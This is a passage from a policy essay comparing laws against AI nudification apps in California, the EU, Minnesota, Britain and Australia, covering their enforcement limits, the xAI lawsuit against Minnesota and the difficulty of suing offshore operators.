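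A victim can recover between $1,500 and $50,000 in statutory damages, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A public prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, and doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm.

An operator can use a front payment account for four weeks and abandon it before the thirty-day deadline. The rule should work better against companies that serve the same site for years, such as a web host or the provider of its login button.

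Some of those companies may escape liability. AB 621 does not apply to conduct protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, and it exempts internet providers that only carry traffic. A web host has a more obvious claim to Section 230 protection than a company that collects the payments. Chiu's letters to Apple and Google rely on that distinction.

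### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

Under the regulation, the clauses containing the ban "shall apply from 2 December 2026", an exception to the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) also gives the December date. Published accounts disagree, however. Tech Jack Solutions, for example, gave 2 August.

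A provider can break the rule by offering a system intended to make the prohibited material. It can also break the rule by offering a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and makes the material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. Most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested put any face on any nude body. Offering such an app would probably break the rule in the second way, even if its developer advertised it for another purpose, such as holiday jokes.

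The regulation requires safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A system intended for consensual intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The ban does not apply to pictures that leave intimate parts covered, so the bikini apps that the Tech Transparency Project counted as violations of Google's rules may be legal in Europe.

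The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act applies whichever figure is lower. For a nudify site with the average income implied by Lakatos's estimate, 7% is about $30,000. The ban is therefore a much greater financial threat to a large company that is careless with its image tool than to a small one whose business is undressing people in images. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would matter more to the small operator if they could enforce it.

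Who enforces the ban depends on the system. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and those embedded in very large platforms. Grok on X fits that description. National authorities, whose resources and priorities vary, would normally handle a nudify site that runs on someone else's open model.

The ban on use applies to "deployers", which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It covers a freelancer who makes a fake nude for a client, but probably not a man who makes one of his neighbour at home, though national criminal law may apply to him. Many details remain open, since the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban is only days old,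 so nobody can yet have measured its effect on traffic or availability.

### Minnesota's ban, on hold

Minnesota went further than California by banning the nudification function wherever it appears. Its law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part not shown in the original. The law passed 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), and took effect on 1 August 2026.

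The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can claim up to three times their actual damages, according to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026). Twenty images could cost a company $10 million, so even one with good filters has reason to worry about the few requests that get through.

Grok's developer, xAI, sued on 27 July, arguing that the law is an overbroad restriction on speech. A district judge twice refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the second refusal mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* that the US Justice Department had supported xAI.

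On 2 October the regional federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It was the latest reported ruling, and it does not decide whether the ban is constitutional.

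Researchers could still use the two months between the start date and the pause. If nudify sites blocked Minnesotans in August and readmitted them in October, traffic from Minnesota should have dipped compared with traffic from Wisconsin or Iowa. No one appears to have published that comparison.

### Creation offences in Britain and a withdrawal from Australia

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence took effect in February 2026. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it covers customers even if they never show the image to anyone.

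Medeiros and colleagues argue that even laws against creating images don't deter the people who distribute the tools. The British government accepted part of that argument in December 2025, when it announced plans to outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools. Medeiros and colleagues also list the EU's AI Act among laws that don't cover the tools, though the 2026 amendment largely addresses that criticism for finished apps.

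In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company whose nudify services were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In November, eSafety announced that the company had blocked Australian visitors.

The block applied only in Australia, so it did not protect an Australian woman if someone in another country uploaded her photo. The company may also have lost little revenue, since 100,000 visits is a small number for a leading nudify business. That figure is a rough baseline, but it covers only one company. To find out whether Australians made fewer images, eSafety would need to know how many of those visitors went to a competitor, and there seems to be no public estimate.

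### Clothoff and the difficulty of enforcing a judgment

In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind Clothoff in federal court, alleging that a classmate had used the app to turn a photo of her, taken when she was 14, into a fake nude. Such a lawsuit can be hard to pursue because the company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that people in Belarus run it.

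A plaintiff suing Clothoff in a US court must first deliver the court papers to the company by a method the court accepts, which can take months when the registered address is little more than a mailbox. If the company doesn't respond, she can ask for a default judgment. But a US court can't directly order a bank in another country to hand over the money, so she would have to ask a court there to enforce the judgment. Even a cooperative court could do little unless she found assets in its territory, and Clothoff has taken payments through changing front accounts.

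Courts often refuse to enforce another government's penalties, although they may enforce compensation awarded to a victim. The civil penalties San Francisco seeks from foreign companies may therefore be harder to collect than damages won by the teenager.

An operator's home country has more power over it than foreign authorities do. Itai Tech, a British company, is one of the defendants against which San Francisco expects a default judgment. In November 2025 the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the company £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages on a nudify site. The age-check rule does not address whether the women in the pictures consented, but Ofcom could enforce it without persuading a foreign court to act.

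A default judgment can be useful even if the defendant never pays. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Fortune that Chiu could take such orders to registrars, web hosts and payment processors. These companies may be in the United States even if the operator is not, and they have no reason to defy a court for one customer.

The Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, has taken a similar approach. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that his seizure of 12 domains in September 2026 began with one woman's complaint. Bragg had not charged anyone. He acknowledged that many more sites remained and called the companies hosting the content a good starting point. Prosecutors can therefore remove sites without first finding their owners, but the owners can reopen them.

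Shared infrastructure complicates this approach. A large web host may serve thousands of lawful businesses, so a court can order it to drop one customer but can hardly shut it down. If a prosecutor seizes the domain of a site that rents its image generator from a supplier, the supplier can keep serving other resellers. A more basic limit is that older open models without safeguards "continue to circulate online", according to Chiu's complaint, as quoted by KQED.

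### What a ban should cover

The California, EU and Minnesota laws differ in which products and people they cover, and the differences matter most in borderline cases. The table gives the most likely reading of each law. Courts have settled few of these points, and Minnesota's law is on hold.

| Case | California AB 621 | EU amendment | Minnesota ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated nudify site | Covered | Covered | Covered |
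| A photo editor with no nudity filter | Probably not, since nudes aren't its main purpose | Covered if misuse is foreseeable and easy | Probably covered |
| A payment company serving a nudify site | Presumed liable 30 days after notice | Not the target of this ban | Unclear |
| A LoRA of a real woman | Possibly, as help to someone who publishes | Unclear, since a LoRA is not a complete system | Possibly exempt if using it takes skill |
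| A customer who keeps the image private | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not the target |

California's "primary purpose" test protects ordinary editing software, but it also encourages operators to add a few innocent features and call the result a photo editor. The network of disguised apps that WIRED uncovered already did something like this to get past app reviewers. The EU's test is harder to evade because it depends on what a system readily does, but honest developers must guess which safeguards a regulator will consider adequate. Minnesota exempts tools that depend on the user's own technical or artistic skill. This protects conventional image editors, but may also protect some of the model files that experienced makers prefer.

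Some campaigners think these distinctions are unnecessary. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations, including Thorn, called for a complete ban on nudifiers, saying the function "serves no good purpose". That argument is persuasive for a site that undresses strangers, but less so for the technical capability, which the EU regulation leaves available for medical uses and for adults who consent. Minnesota's prohibition, as MPR News describes it, depends on what the image shows and does not mention consent, so an adult performer who wanted AI nudes of herself might be unable to find a lawful tool there.

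The free-speech objection is stronger in the United States than in Europe. The EU regulation describes its ban as a justified interference with free expression, limited to realistic, non-consensual depictions of identifiable people. US courts are often sceptical of laws that single out speech by its content, and software that produces images may have some protection too. Legal experts warned of such challenges in Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Richard Tang, a developer Chiu sued, argued that his tool was protected speech and invoked Section 230, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. He later settled, so his case won't produce a ruling, but Minnesota's appeal might.

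A narrower law would be easier to defend. Few people would claim a right to sell fake nudes of a schoolgirl, and xAI does not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in curbing such images. It is harder to say whether a state may impose huge penalties on the maker of a general-purpose tool because some users get around its filters. A law that required reasonable safeguards, as the EU's does, would reduce the risk to lawful speech while still covering a site with no safeguards.

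Safety researchers need to be able to test these filters legally. The EU regulation expressly allows testing for child abuse material where national law recognises a legitimate reason. It has no such exemption for adult images, but researchers who test apps with AI-generated faces may not need one, because the ban protects only identifiable people. An explicit exemption would still help researchers who want to test whether filters work as well on real photographs of consenting volunteers, especially in places where the law applies regardless of consent.

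There is also disagreement over how far up the supply chain liability should go. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European digital-rights group, argued that a person who strips the safeguards from a model should be liable, not the model's original provider. The EU's exception for significant technical modification partly follows this logic. The exception is fair to a developer who made a serious effort at safeguards, but it would be too generous to one who released a model whose filter anyone could switch off in a minute. The draft guidelines could help by giving examples of changes that count as significant.

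AB 621 could also lead hosts and payment companies to drop a lawful adult business after a notice, without a court finding. The law reduces this risk by requiring evidence and by covering only services made mainly for sexual deepfakes. But, as with the 48-hour removal rule, a company risks far less by complying than by refusing. Letting the business contest the notice quickly would protect lawful sellers without helping most nudify operators, who would have to identify themselves and produce written consent to do so.
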